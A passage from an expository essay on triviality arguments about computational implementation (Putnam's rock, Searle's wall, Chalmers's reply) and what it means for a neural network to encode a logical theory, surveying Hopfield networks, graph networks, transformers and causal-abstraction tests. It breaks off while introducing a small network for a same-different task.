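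| Minute starting | Rock's states | Alternating automaton | Three-state automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | $s_1$ | A | C |
| 12:01 | $s_2$ | B | D |
| 12:02 | $s_3$ | A | E |
| 12:03 | $s_4$ | B | C |
| 12:04 | $s_5$ | A | D |
| 12:05 | $s_6$ | B | E |
| 12:06 | $s_7$ | A | C |

The first premise is essential because if the rock were in the same total state at 12:00:30 and 12:01:30, that state would belong to both $a$ and $b$, and $f$ would have to give it two values.

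Putnam also held that being in $a$ causes the rock to go into $b$. Chalmers replies that a genuine implementation would make the same transitions under other conditions too. But a 2025 theorem on causal abstraction, which compares interventions on a network with interventions on an algorithm, shows that an unrestricted translation makes that test trivial too.

Many readers first object to the states themselves, since the conditions grouped under $b$ have nothing in common except the minutes in which they occurred. Chalmers does not rely on this objection, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

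Putnam's construction applies to only some networks, because it requires states that don't repeat. The chip that runs a network may never repeat a physical state, but the network's states are lists of activations, and those often recur. The two-neuron network from the previous section cycles between (0, 0) and (1, 1). An interpreter can match it to the alternating automaton, but not to the three-state one, because (0, 0) would have to stand for both C and E. By contrast, a neuron that starts at 1 and halves its value at each update never repeats a state. Its values 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on can stand for the successive steps of any automaton without input.

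### From running to computing

Putnam's alternating automaton takes no input, so it does not compute anything in the way an adding machine does. Scheutz's *Do Walls Compute After All?* extends the construction to automata that read a string of symbols, using a wall as the physical system. Scheutz divides a stretch of time into infinitely many intervals, so that the run fits within it however long the input is. The wall's interior in the first interval stands for the automaton's starting state. In each interval, the wall's surface stands for the next input symbol, and the interior in the following interval stands for the state that the automaton's table then prescribes.

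An automaton might track whether it has read an even or an odd number of 1s. Scheutz's recipe labels the wall's successive interior states even, odd, even, even for the input 110, and even, odd, odd, odd for the input 100. If both labellings are of the same wall over the same few seconds, the surface in the second interval means 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, and the same final state means "even" for the first and "odd" for the second, so the interpreter has changed the mapping along with the input. Scheutz acknowledges that each labelling covers only one input string.

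To extend the construction from automata to functions that return strings, such as addition, Scheutz joins a question $x$ and an answer $y$ with a marker, $x\#y$. The wall then counts as computing $g$ if it ends in an accepting state exactly when $y = g(x)$. The interpreter has to supply the answer along with the question, and the wall only "accepts" it. This is a weak sense of computing a function, even if we set aside questions about the labels. Scheutz takes the construction as evidence that we need a better theory of implementation, not that walls really compute.

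An encoding map is a single function on a network's whole state space, so it cannot change from one input to the next as Scheutz's labelling does. But an unrestricted map can still make a trivial network encode a theory. For example, if a network merely copies its input to its output, and its inputs are pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, each of the 10,000 pairs gives a different settled state. The map can send the state for (3, 4) to the interpretations in which 3 and 4 add up to 7 and to no other number, and treat every other pair likewise. Under intersection, the network then encodes the complete addition table for those numbers, although whoever wrote the map did all the adding.

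### Searle's wall

John Searle gave the best-known version of the triviality argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a lecture to the American Philosophical Association. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

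Searle gave no proof, but the philosopher Jack Copeland later supplied one, which Scheutz sets out. In it, someone runs WordStar on a real computer, records the contents of its registers at every step, and then labels each successive state of the wall with the corresponding entry in the record. Copeland used the proof to identify two faults in this labelling. All the computing happened in the machine that produced the record, and the labels cover only the period of the recording. The unrestricted map $i_L$ has the first fault, because whoever defines it has to work out the models of $L$ before the network can encode anything. Schweizer (2019) reports in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* that Copeland also remarked that the theorem is essentially Newman's objection in different notation.

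Putnam concludes that running the right automaton cannot be what gives something a mind, since rocks run every automaton. That argument fails if a stricter definition of implementation excludes the rock. Searle thinks a stricter definition, such as one requiring causal relations among the program's states, could probably stop a wall from counting as running WordStar. But he thinks the main problem would remain, which is that nothing is a symbol or a program by virtue of its physics alone. Engineers define a carburettor by its physical effects, which limits what it can be made from. They define a computer by its 0s and 1s, and a voltage is a 1 only because someone treats it as a 1. A heart pumps blood whether or not anybody describes it as a pump, but computational states, in Searle's words, are "assigned to the physics".

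d'Avila Garcez and Odense treat arbitrary encoding maps and Searle's wall as the same problem, and conclude that a theory of encoding must restrict the maps. That is an answer to Putnam. By Searle's own account it is no answer to Searle, who would say that someone had assigned a meaning to the network's states even if only one map were acceptable. His point does less damage to claims about networks, however. An interpreter may decide that an activation above 0.5 means "true", but that decision does not determine which states the network settles in. Once the interpreter has fixed the meaning of the activations, the network may turn out not to encode the theory after all.

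### Accepting the argument

Some philosophers accept that every system implements every computation but deny that much follows. Curtis-Trudel lists seven kinds of restriction that others have proposed to avoid the conclusion, including causal, mechanistic and representational ones, and finds none clearly better than the rest. He also explains why the conclusion looks damaging. We might say that a laptop sorts a long list slowly because it uses selection sort, whose running time grows with the square of the list's length, instead of the faster merge sort. That explanation fails if the laptop implements every sorting algorithm at once.

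Curtis-Trudel's solution starts from an observation by the logician Gottlob Frege. A pile of playing cards has no number of its own, since it is both fifty-two cards and one pack. Counting is still not trivial, because the question "how many cards?" specifies what to count. Curtis-Trudel argues that context determines how to describe a system as a computer in much the same way, by supplying a labelling scheme that sorts physical states into types and assigns each type a mathematical value. Chip designers build circuits with two stable voltages, one near 0 volts and one at about 2 or 3 volts, so they have a good reason to sort states by those voltages. Under that scheme, measurements can show that a circuit fails to compute what its designers intended.

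Curtis-Trudel accepts that the labelling for the alternating automaton supports accurate predictions about the rock, such as that if it is in B now, it will be in A next. He admits that the description tells us little about the rock. But the prediction is also unusable, because an interpreter at 12:03 cannot say which physical conditions at 12:04 would count as A. The labelling assigns A to whichever conditions occur then, and it assigns no labels at all after 12:07. A labelling scheme is useful for prediction only if someone can state it before seeing the states it will apply to.

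Schweizer objects to a hidden premise. Suppose the brain implements some formal structure, and a bucket of water also implements it under a suitable mapping. To conclude that the bucket has a mind, we must also assume that implementing the structure is enough for having one. Schweizer rejects that premise but keeps the liberal view of implementation. If someone points out that the bucket implements the brain's program, he answers "Yes, and so what?", because the bucket does nothing that calls for a psychological explanation.

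An explanation has to meet stricter conditions, but Schweizer derives these from the thing to be explained. For example, a computational description of a drinks machine has to take real coins as inputs and real cans as outputs, and the steps in between have to follow the machine's internal workings. We can then use the description to predict what the machine will do next. Schweizer calls this taking a "computational stance", and denies that there is any deeper fact about whether a system really implements a computation. Curtis-Trudel leaves open whether some labelling schemes are privileged in a deeper sense. *A Perspective on Putnam's Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) also accepts the theorem, and looks for an algorithm that would identify which automata a given physical system "naturally" implements.

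On either philosopher's view, the question "does this network encode $L$?" is incomplete until we specify a map, like asking for the number of a pile of cards without saying what to count. Once we specify the map, the answer can be no. Choosing a map is harder for a trained network that nobody designed to encode anything, because the purpose of the investigation may leave many maps open.

### Counting the theories

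A restriction's effect depends on how many theories the remaining maps allow, and we can count those theories for a small network. Suppose the language has exactly two atoms, A and B, so fifteen theories have at least one model. Suppose also that the network has two neurons and cycles between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and that we aggregate by union.

If each state can map to any set of interpretations, the union of those sets can be any of the fifteen nonempty sets, so the network encodes all fifteen theories. If each state must map to exactly one interpretation, chosen freely, the network still encodes ten theories, four with a single model and six with two.

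Now require a neurons-as-atoms map that sends each state to all the interpretations that agree with it. The interpreter can still choose the polarity, that is, whether 1 means true or false. If each neuron can have its own polarity, two theories remain. When both neurons have the same polarity, the atoms always match, and the network encodes $A \leftrightarrow B$. When the polarities differ, the atoms always differ, and it encodes $A \leftrightarrow \neg B$. Odense and d'Avila Garcez require a shared polarity, which leaves only $A \leftrightarrow B$. (Their definition does not say that the function $g$ must give 0 and 1 different truth values. These counts assume that it does.)

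There is a single answer partly because the network is symmetric. Reversing the polarity swaps (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the set of settled states stays the same. A network that settles only on (1, 1) lacks this symmetry. Under a shared polarity, it encodes $A \wedge B$ if 1 means true and $\neg A \wedge \neg B$ if 1 means false.

| Permitted maps | Settles on (0, 0) and (1, 1) | Settles only on (1, 1) |
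|---|---|---|
| Any set of interpretations for each state | 15 | 15 |
| Any single interpretation for each state | 10 | 4 |
| Neurons-as-atoms, polarity chosen per neuron | 2 | 4 |
| Neurons-as-atoms, one shared polarity | 1 | 2 |

In larger networks the restriction excludes far more. Six atoms have 64 interpretations, so there are $2^{64} - 1$ theories with at least one model, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. An unrestricted map can make a network of six visible binary neurons encode any of them. If each atom is paired with its own neuron and all the pairs share a polarity, there are 720 pairings and two polarities, so a given network can encode at most 1,440 theories. If someone picked a theory at random before looking at the network, the chance that any of these maps would fit it is less than one in $10^{16}$. The theories people propose are simpler than random ones and may fit by accident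 more often. Even so, a match under a restricted map is evidence about the network, unlike a match under an unrestricted map.

Distributed-atoms maps give the interpreter more freedom, because the interpreter also chooses which pattern names which atom. In the earlier example with objects $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the network makes $R_1$ and $R_2$ true of every object except $d$, which has the pattern (0, 0). If the interpreter swaps the patterns for $a$ and $d$, the same network encodes a theory in which both predicates are false of $a$ and true of every other object. When the interpreter can choose patterns freely, the network's behaviour determines only how many objects each predicate applies to, which is Newman's objection again. The handwritten-digit example from d'Avila Garcez and Odense avoids this problem because its objects are the images themselves, so the interpreter has no patterns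 to choose.

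## Fixing the mapping in advance: built networks and proofs about whole architectures

An interpreter who chooses the encoding map before seeing the network cannot tailor the map to a theory. Engineers who write rules into a network first decide which neuron stands for which atom, then set the weights so that the network follows the rules. Theorists who study whole types of network similarly fix one way of reading inputs and outputs, then prove which formulas those networks can match.

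### Writing a logic program into weights

A logic program is a set of rules such as "C if A". The four-neuron network from the earlier sections runs the program $P$ with the rules "C if A" and "C if B" and the fact A. Its meaning comes from a fixed-point operator, $T_P$, which applies every rule once. Given a set $M$ of atoms assumed true, the operator returns the head of each rule whose conditions all belong to $M$:

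$$T_P(M) = \{H : P \text{ has a rule "}H \text{ if } X_1 \wedge \dots \wedge X_k\text{" with } X_1, \dots, X_k \in M\}$$

A fact is a rule with no conditions, so it always belongs to the result. Starting from the empty set, the operator gives $\{A\}$, then $\{A, C\}$, then $\{A, C\}$ again, so $\{A, C\}$ is a fixed point. In it, A and C are true and B is false.

The network needs two updates for each application of $T_P$, because the signal from A or B has to pass through the hidden neuron h to reach C:

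| Updates | State (A, B, h, C) | Applications of $T_P$ | True atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | none |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | | |
| 2 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | A |
| 3 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | | |
| 4 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | A, C |

The match holds from all sixteen starting states. After two updates A is 1, B is 0, and C is 1 exactly when A or B was 1 at the start. Odense and d'Avila Garcez prove that such a match is enough for a semantic encoding under union, provided that every model of the program has a state that represents it and that the network and the operator always reach a fixed point.

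The last condition excludes some simple programs. With the rules "A if B" and "B if A", the operator turns $\{A\}$ into $\{B\}$ and $\{B\}$ back into $\{A\}$. A network in which two neurons copy each other has the settled states (0, 0) and (1, 1), which represent the program's two models, but it also has a cycle between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The union of the settled states and the cycle contains every interpretation, so the network encodes only logical truths.

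What a network encodes also depends on the choice of logic. In a logic program, an atom is false unless some rule makes it true. Ordinary propositional logic has no such convention, so the knowledge base $\{A \to C,\ B \to C,\ A\}$ has a second model, in which B is true. The four-neuron network never represents that model. Under the propositional reading, the network is a neural model of the three sentences, but it semantically encodes $\{A, \neg B, C\}$.

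KBANN and CILP, the two early systems from the background section, encoded programs in networks that could then learn from examples. KBANN handled programs without negation or circular rules, using a feed-forward network with a smooth activation function in place of the on-off threshold. For a simplified version with binary neurons, Odense and d'Avila Garcez prove that every program of this kind can be encoded in a feed-forward network with positive weights, and that every such network encodes a program of this kind. Positive weights correspond to the lack of negation because turning an input on can never turn a later neuron off.

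CILP also allows negated conditions and circular rules. Its input and output layers represent atoms, and the hidden layer between them has one neuron for each rule. The output layer gives the result of applying $T_P$ to the input layer. Connections carry this result back to the input layer, and the process repeats until the result stops changing, if the program has a fixed point to reach. Activations lie between −1 and 1. Those above a threshold mean true, those below its negative mean false, and those in between mean unknown.

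These proofs apply only to the weights the engineers chose. d'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that further training may erase the rules. After training, the original map can still be used, but someone has to check again whether the network encodes the program under it.

### The price of one neuron per atom

All these networks use a neurons-as-atoms map, so a knowledge base with $n$ atoms needs at least $n$ visible neurons. This rules out infinite domains and many finite ones. In the handwritten-digit example, each image has 784 pixels. With 256 shades of grey, there are $256^{784}$ possible images, or about $10^{1888}$, and the relation "smaller than" has an atom for every pair of them.

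Distributed-atoms maps avoid this problem. Odense and d'Avila Garcez also describe a method that represents a whole interpretation by a real number and approximates $T_P$ as closely as desired. For example, the truth value of the $n$th atom in a list could determine the number's $n$th digit. A single activation could then encode the truth values of infinitely many atoms, but only with infinitely many digits. In a real network, each additional atom requires more precision.

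### Patterns that stand for sentences

In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed using tensor products to encode sentences themselves. Each symbol has a vector, and so does each position a symbol can occupy. Multiplying every component of the symbol's vector by every component of the position's vector gives a grid of numbers that represents the symbol in that position. The grid for a sentence is the sum of the grids for its parts.

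For a small example, let $A = (1, 1)$ and $B = (1, -1)$, and use the same two vectors for the positions, with $(1, 1)$ for the left side of a conjunction and $(1, -1)$ for the right. Then

$$A \wedge B:\ \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B \wedge A:\ \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

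Four neurons can hold either grid. The two sentences have different patterns, as an encoding of syntax requires. Multiplying the grid by the left-hand position vector and dividing by 2 recovers the left-hand symbol. For $A \wedge B$ this gives $(1, 1)$, which is $A$. A network can also reason with the grids directly, without unpacking the sentence. For example, reversing the signs in the second column swaps the two sides of any conjunction, which is a valid inference. However, with these vectors, each further level of nesting doubles the number of neurons.

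Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had set a stricter standard in 1988. They observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this by saying that the two thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to those parts. On this view, the parts must be present whenever the whole thought is, and must have effects of their own. In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued that tensor products fail this test. In the example, $A$ on the left contributes 1 to each of the four neurons, but in the grid for $A \wedge B$ two neurons are at 0 and two are at 2. No neuron or group of neurons is in the state that stands for $A$ on the left, so Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that this part does not exist in the network and cannot cause anything.

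That conclusion doesn't follow if a part can be a component of a pattern. Adding −2 to both numbers in the bottom row turns $A \wedge B$ into $B \wedge B$, which changes the left-hand symbol but not the right-hand one. Any later layer that reads the left side will respond to the change. Researchers can test whether a particular network has such a layer by changing activations and observing the results.

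### Hopfield networks and penalty logic

A proof about an entire class of networks fixes the map for every network in it. d'Avila Garcez and Odense list three such results as equivalences. The results pair Hopfield networks with penalty logic, a type of graph network with a counting logic, and transformers with first-order logic that includes majority quantifiers. An equivalence must hold in both directions, from networks to knowledge bases and back, but only some of the underlying theorems prove both.

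A Hopfield network consists of binary neurons with symmetric connections. When its neurons update one at a time, a quantity called energy never rises. For two neurons with activations $a$ and $b$, connection weight $w$ and biases $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$, the energy is

$$E = -w\,ab - \beta_A a - \beta_B b.$$

Now take a penalty-logic knowledge base in which violating $A \leftrightarrow B$ costs 3 and violating $A$ costs 1. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the total penalty is

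$$3(a + b - 2ab) + (1 - a) = 1 + 2a + 3b - 6ab.$$

Apart from the constant 1, this is the energy of a network with $w = 6$, $\beta_A = -2$ and $\beta_B = -3$. The network behaves as follows:

| State (A, B) | Penalty | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | stays |
| (0, 0) | 1 | stays |
| (1, 0) | 3 | goes to (0, 0) if A updates first, to (1, 1) if B does |
| (0, 1) | 4 | goes to (1, 1) if A updates first, to (0, 0) if B does |

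Gadi Pinkas proved that the energies of every Hopfield network rank its states as the penalties of some penalty-logic knowledge base do. Odense and d'Avila Garcez use this result and its converse, also due to Pinkas, that every such knowledge base has a network whose energies rank its interpretations correctly. The network may need hidden neurons, because each weight links only two neurons, but the penalty for violating $A \vee B \vee C$ involves a product of three activations.

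The example's knowledge base has one model, the interpretation with the lowest penalty, in which both atoms are true. But a network that starts at (0, 0) settles there, because switching on either neuron alone would raise the energy. The union of the two settled states gives the theory $A \leftrightarrow B$, so the network does not semantically encode the knowledge base we derived its weights from. Odense and d'Avila Garcez prove a semantic encoding only for Hopfield networks that always reach their lowest energy. They give local minima such as (0, 0) as the reason they cannot prove full equivalence. Simulated annealing, which adds random changes and gradually reduces them, can get a network out of these minima.

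### Graph networks and counting logics

A graph neural network works on a set of nodes joined by edges, such as people and their friendships. Each node has a vector, which each layer updates by combining it with an aggregate, often the sum, of the neighbours' vectors. After the last layer, the network accepts or rejects each node. The corresponding logic, graded modal logic, describes a node by its labels and by formulas such as $\Diamond_{\ge 2}\,\mathrm{Blue}$, which means that at least two neighbours are blue. A network can compute this by adding 1 for every blue neighbour and checking whether the sum is at least 2.

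Hauke and Wałęga (2025), in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2*, recount two theorems that Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020. According to one, networks that aggregate only over neighbours can express exactly those first-order properties that graded modal logic can define. Such networks can also express properties outside first-order logic. For example, a network can accept nodes with more red neighbours than blue ones, which no first-order formula can express for graphs of every size. Later researchers added arithmetic to the logic to cover networks of this kind. *A Modal Logic for Explaining some Graph Neural Networks* (2023), for instance, extends graded modal logic to capture networks that sum the vectors of each node's neighbours and clip the results to between 0 and 1.

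Barceló and colleagues also proved that graph networks with a readout can express everything in the logic $C^2$, which allows only two variables but includes quantifiers such as "at least five nodes". In a network with a readout, each layer also gives every node an aggregate over the whole graph. These are the graph networks on d'Avila Garcez and Odense's list. Barceló and colleagues left the converse open, and Hauke and Wałęga showed that it is false, so the claimed equivalence fails.

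Their counterexample is the property of being a strict linear order, in which the edges rank all the nodes from first to last. The usual definition requires that if $x$ points to $y$ and $y$ points to $z$, then $x$ points to $z$. This uses three variables, and Hauke and Wałęga prove that no $C^2$ formula defines the property. The network assigns $10^n$ to each node with $n$ incoming edges, then adds up the numbers of the nodes those edges come from. In an order of four nodes, the numbers are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and the sums are 0, 1, 11 and 111. The readout accepts the graph if all the numbers differ and each node numbered $10^n$ has a sum whose digits are $n$ ones. In a three-node cycle, every node has the number 10, so the network rejects the graph.

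In *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*, Funk and Kojelis (2026) recognise the same property using only sums instead of exponentials. They prove that a graph with $n$ nodes is a strict linear order exactly when it has $\binom{n}{2}$ edges and $\binom{n}{3}$ walks of two edges. With three nodes, for example, an order and a cycle both have three edges, but the order has one such walk and the cycle has three. Six layers are enough to check both counts.

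Funk and Kojelis also find that an exact match returns if no node has more than a fixed number of neighbours, as in molecules and road networks, or if aggregation over neighbours stops counting at a fixed limit. In either case, the first-order properties that the networks can express are those of graded modal logic with added formulas for "at least $k$ nodes in the graph". *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2025) establishes that if the readout also stops counting at a limit, the match covers every property the networks can express.

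*Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Wałęga and Cuenca Grau, 2026) defines classes of networks by their behavior instead of their construction. One class contains the networks that never switch from accepting to rejecting when the graph becomes part of a larger one. This class corresponds exactly to existential graded modal logic, a fragment of graded modal logic.

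### Transformers and majority logic

A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, processes a string of tokens, such as words or characters. Its attention mechanism lets each position take a weighted average of information from other positions. In first-order logic with majority, the quantifiers range over positions in the string, and $\mathsf{M}i.\,\varphi(i)$ means that $\varphi$ holds for at least half of them. The sentence

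$$\mathsf{M}i.\,a(i)\ \wedge\ \mathsf{M}j.\,b(j)\ \wedge\ \neg\exists k, \ell.\,\big(a(k) \wedge b(\ell) \wedge \ell < k\big)$$

is true of *aaaabbbb* but false of *aaabbbbb*. At least half the letters must be *a* and at least half *b*, and no *b* may come before an *a*.

In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove that for every transformer whose number of bits per activation grows at most logarithmically with the string's length, some sentence of this logic gives the same answer on every string. With a fixed number of bits, attention could not spread evenly over a very long string, because the weights would round to zero. The theorem does not show the converse, that every sentence of the logic has a matching transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal note this in a footnote and add that they believe many sentences have none. The theorem therefore does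 not establish the equivalence on d'Avila Garcez and Odense's list.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove a two-way result for a different kind of transformer in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*. They append blank tokens to the input and idealise attention so that each position averages only over the positions with the highest score. If the number of blanks can grow as any fixed power of the input length, these transformers recognise exactly the sets of strings that the majority logic can define.

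Merrill and Sabharwal build a transformer from a formula with $k$ variables by adding $n^k$ blank tokens to a string of length $n$, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. With two variables and four letters, there are 16 blanks. Each layer evaluates the next larger subformulas, and each blank stores the truth value of every subformula under its assignment as the sign of a number. To evaluate $\exists i.\,\varphi$, a blank attends to all the blanks that agree with it on every variable except $i$, and obtains the fraction for which $\varphi$ is true. With four positions, that fraction is 0 if $\varphi$ holds nowhere and at least 1/4 otherwise, so the network compares it with 1/8.

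| Networks | Logic | Every network has a formula | Every formula has a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield, comparing energies | penalty logic | yes | yes |
| Graph, neighbours only | graded modal logic | only for first-order properties | yes |
| Graph, with readout | $C^2$ | no, even for first-order properties | yes |
| Graph, with readout and limited counting | graded modal logic with global counting | yes | yes |
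| Transformers, logarithmic precision | first-order logic with majority | yes | unproved, and doubtful |
| Transformers, padded and idealised | first-order logic with majority | yes | yes |

### Does a softmax layer encode "exactly one label"?

Some claims about architecture concern a single layer. Many classifiers end in a softmax layer, which turns any list of numbers $z_1, \dots, z_N$ into positive numbers that sum to 1:

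$$y_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_N}}$$

d'Avila Garcez and Odense say that every network with such a layer encodes the knowledge base "exactly one of $Y_1, \dots, Y_N$ is true", whatever its weights. But the inputs 2, 1 and 0 yield outputs of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, none of which is 0 or 1, so we still need a rule that turns these numbers into truth values.

If "true" means above 0.5, at most one label is true, because two outputs that sum to at most 1 cannot both exceed 0.5. But with outputs of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, no label is true, and if we lower the threshold to 0.3, two are. If we instead treat the outputs as probabilities of independent labels, outputs of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 give only about a 0.55 chance that exactly one label is true. If they describe a single random draw of one label, the chance is 1, but only because we have assumed that exactly one label is drawn.

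The rule does hold if we count the largest output as true and the rest as false, barring ties. d'Avila Garcez and Odense include this selection in their description of the layer, but it works equally well without softmax, which doesn't change the order of the outputs. This selection falls outside the neurons-as-atoms maps, because whether $Y_1$ is true now depends on every output. To stay within them, we would have to add the selection to the network as a final step that outputs 1 for the largest and 0 for the others. Even then, the network semantically encodes "exactly one" only if every label is selected for some input. A classifier that never selects $Y_3$ satisfies the rule but encodes a stronger theory that includes $\neg Y_3$.

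### Same function, different hidden states

The results for graph networks and transformers concern functions from inputs to outputs. Odense and d'Avila Garcez connect them to semantic encoding with a theorem about feed-forward networks. If $\alpha$ stands for the output, such a network computes whether $\varphi$ is true exactly when it semantically encodes $\alpha \leftrightarrow \varphi$ under a map that depends only on the input and output neurons.

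These proofs can show that a type of network can compute a function, or that no network of that type can. They do not show that training will find the right weights, or that the hidden states of a trained network stand for the parts of a formula. A proof that a matching formula exists may also give no practical way to write it down. For example, two networks of binary neurons, each with two hidden neurons, can both compute "A or B, but not both" in different ways. In one, the hidden neurons compute $A \vee B$ and $A \wedge B$, and the output is on when only the first is on. In the other, they compute $A \wedge \neg B$ and $\neg A \wedge B$, and the output is on when either is on.

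| Input (A, B) | Output of both | Hidden neurons of one | Hidden neurons of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The formulas $(A \vee B) \wedge \neg(A \wedge B)$ and $(A \wedge \neg B) \vee (\neg A \wedge B)$ are logically equivalent, so either one describes both networks' outputs, but each describes the hidden neurons of only one. In the padded transformer, the stored numbers stand for parts of the formula because Merrill and Sabharwal built it that way, and a trained transformer with the same outputs might work quite differently. As Merrill and Sabharwal noted in 2022, each part of a formula is a condition on the input, whereas a transformer's internal modules map one set of hidden vectors to another. To find out which formula, if any, describes the steps inside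 a trained network, researchers have to examine its hidden neurons and see what happens when they change them.

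## Testing the mapping by intervening on the network

Chalmers objected to Putnam that a mapping must also hold for what the system would have done under other conditions. We can check this for a rock only in thought experiments, but in an artificial neural network, researchers can change any activation, let the network continue, and compare the result with what the mapping predicts.

### Chalmers's reply to Putnam

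Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, divides the reply into three steps. The first step adds the requirements that the match between physical states and automaton states survive small disturbances, such as one extra photon hitting the rock, and that it cover transitions that never took place. For example, a machine that has only ever added 2 and 3 counts as an adder only if it would have given 9 for 4 and 5.

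Putnam's labelling of the rock ignores both requirements, but Chalmers himself showed in 1996 that a slightly richer object can meet them trivially. It needs a clock, which is a part that runs reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which is a part with many settings that stays wherever it starts. Take an automaton without input in which A leads to B, B leads to A, and C leads to A. Label the first clock state A when the dial is at 1, and let the later labels follow the automaton. C has not come up yet, so label the first clock state C when the dial is at 2, and continue from there:

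| Dial setting | Clock state 1 | Clock state 2 | Clock state 3 | Clock state 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A | B |
| 2 | C | A | B | A |

If the dial is actually at 1, the object never enters C, but if the dial had been at 2, the object would have gone from C to A, as the automaton requires. Chalmers notes that putting a wristwatch inside the rock would supply both the clock and the dial. Two kinds of neuron from the earlier sections could also serve as these parts, with one that halves its value at each update as the clock and one that keeps its starting value as the dial.

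The second step requires inputs and outputs of the right physical kind. A wall is not a word processor, because it has no keys to press and displays no text. This requirement restricts what a system can compute, but hardly restricts how the system computes it. Chalmers showed that if a system has a dial, an input memory and the right input-output behaviour, it implements every automaton with that behaviour. An input memory is a part that goes into a different state for every sequence of inputs, as a tape recorder does.

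In the third step, Chalmers replaces automata whose whole state is a single label with combinatorial-state automata, whose state is a list $[S_1, \dots, S_n]$. Each entry has a rule that gives its new value from the old list and the input. To implement the automaton, a system needs a separate part for each entry, and the parts must affect one another as the rules require. A network of binary neurons already has this form, with one entry per neuron.

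### What counts as a separate part

Sprevak objects that replacing the label with a list achieves nothing by itself, because any list of whole numbers can be packed into a single number. For example, $[1, 0, 2]$ becomes $2^1 \times 3^0 \times 5^2 = 50$, and factoring 50 recovers the list. The result is an automaton with the same transitions but single-label states, and Chalmers agrees that automata of this kind are trivial to implement. The third step therefore works only if each entry is required to correspond to an independent part of the system.

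Chalmers proposes that each part should occupy its own region of space. Sprevak finds this too strict, because radio signals of different frequencies can occupy the same space and ordinary computers move data around in memory. The proposal is also too lenient. If we divide a rock into adjoining regions, each region is an open system, so by Putnam's theorem it can go through any series of states we like, and we can treat the borders between regions as inputs and outputs. Sprevak adds that extending this construction to transitions that never took place is not hard, but does not explain how.

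Another objection, about generality, is that rewriting a Turing machine as a combinatorial-state automaton mixes its data and control states in a single list. A Turing machine is an idealised computer whose head reads and writes symbols on a tape, and it keeps its data on the tape and its control states in the head. Sprevak still thinks Chalmers is right to require independent parts, but would define independence by what the parts represent.

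Two parts can also be defined as independent if someone can intervene to set either one without disturbing the other. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop Chalmers's idea in this way.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. An intervention replaces some of these rules, usually with constants. Call the network $\mathcal{L}$ and the algorithm $\mathcal{H}$. A translation has two parts: $\tau$ takes states of the network to states of the algorithm, and $\omega$ takes interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The basic requirement of causal abstraction is that

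$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. In other words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm.

As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, this equation does not specify where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented. A stricter relation, constructive abstraction, specifies this by giving each variable its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups, and a function that computes the variable's value from its group. Some neurons may belong to no group.

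The usual test is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations of one group of neurons, then runs it on another input, the base, while holding that group at the recorded values. The network passes if its output matches the algorithm's output on the base when the corresponding variable is set to its value from the source.

This test can distinguish the two networks in the previous section that compute "A or B, but not both". Suppose the base is (1, 0), the source is (0, 1), and we transfer the value of the first hidden neuron from the source to the base. In one network that neuron computes $A \vee B$, which is true for both inputs, so the output remains 1. In the other it computes $A \wedge \neg B$, which is false for the source, so the transfer turns the neuron off and the output becomes 0.

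### A network that compares two pairs

Psychologists have long used a task in which an animal or a child sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike in being same or different. Two matching pairs count as alike, and so do two mismatched pairs. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it. A natural algorithm uses two intermediate variables, with 1 for "same" and 0 for "different":

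$$B_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad B_2 = [A_3 = A_4], \qquad C = [B_1 = B_2].$$

The square brackets stand for 1 if the equation inside is true and 0 if it is false. Geiger and colleagues give a small network that implements this algorithm. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons, and one output $y$. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by a matrix and then replaces negative results with 0, an operation called ReLU:

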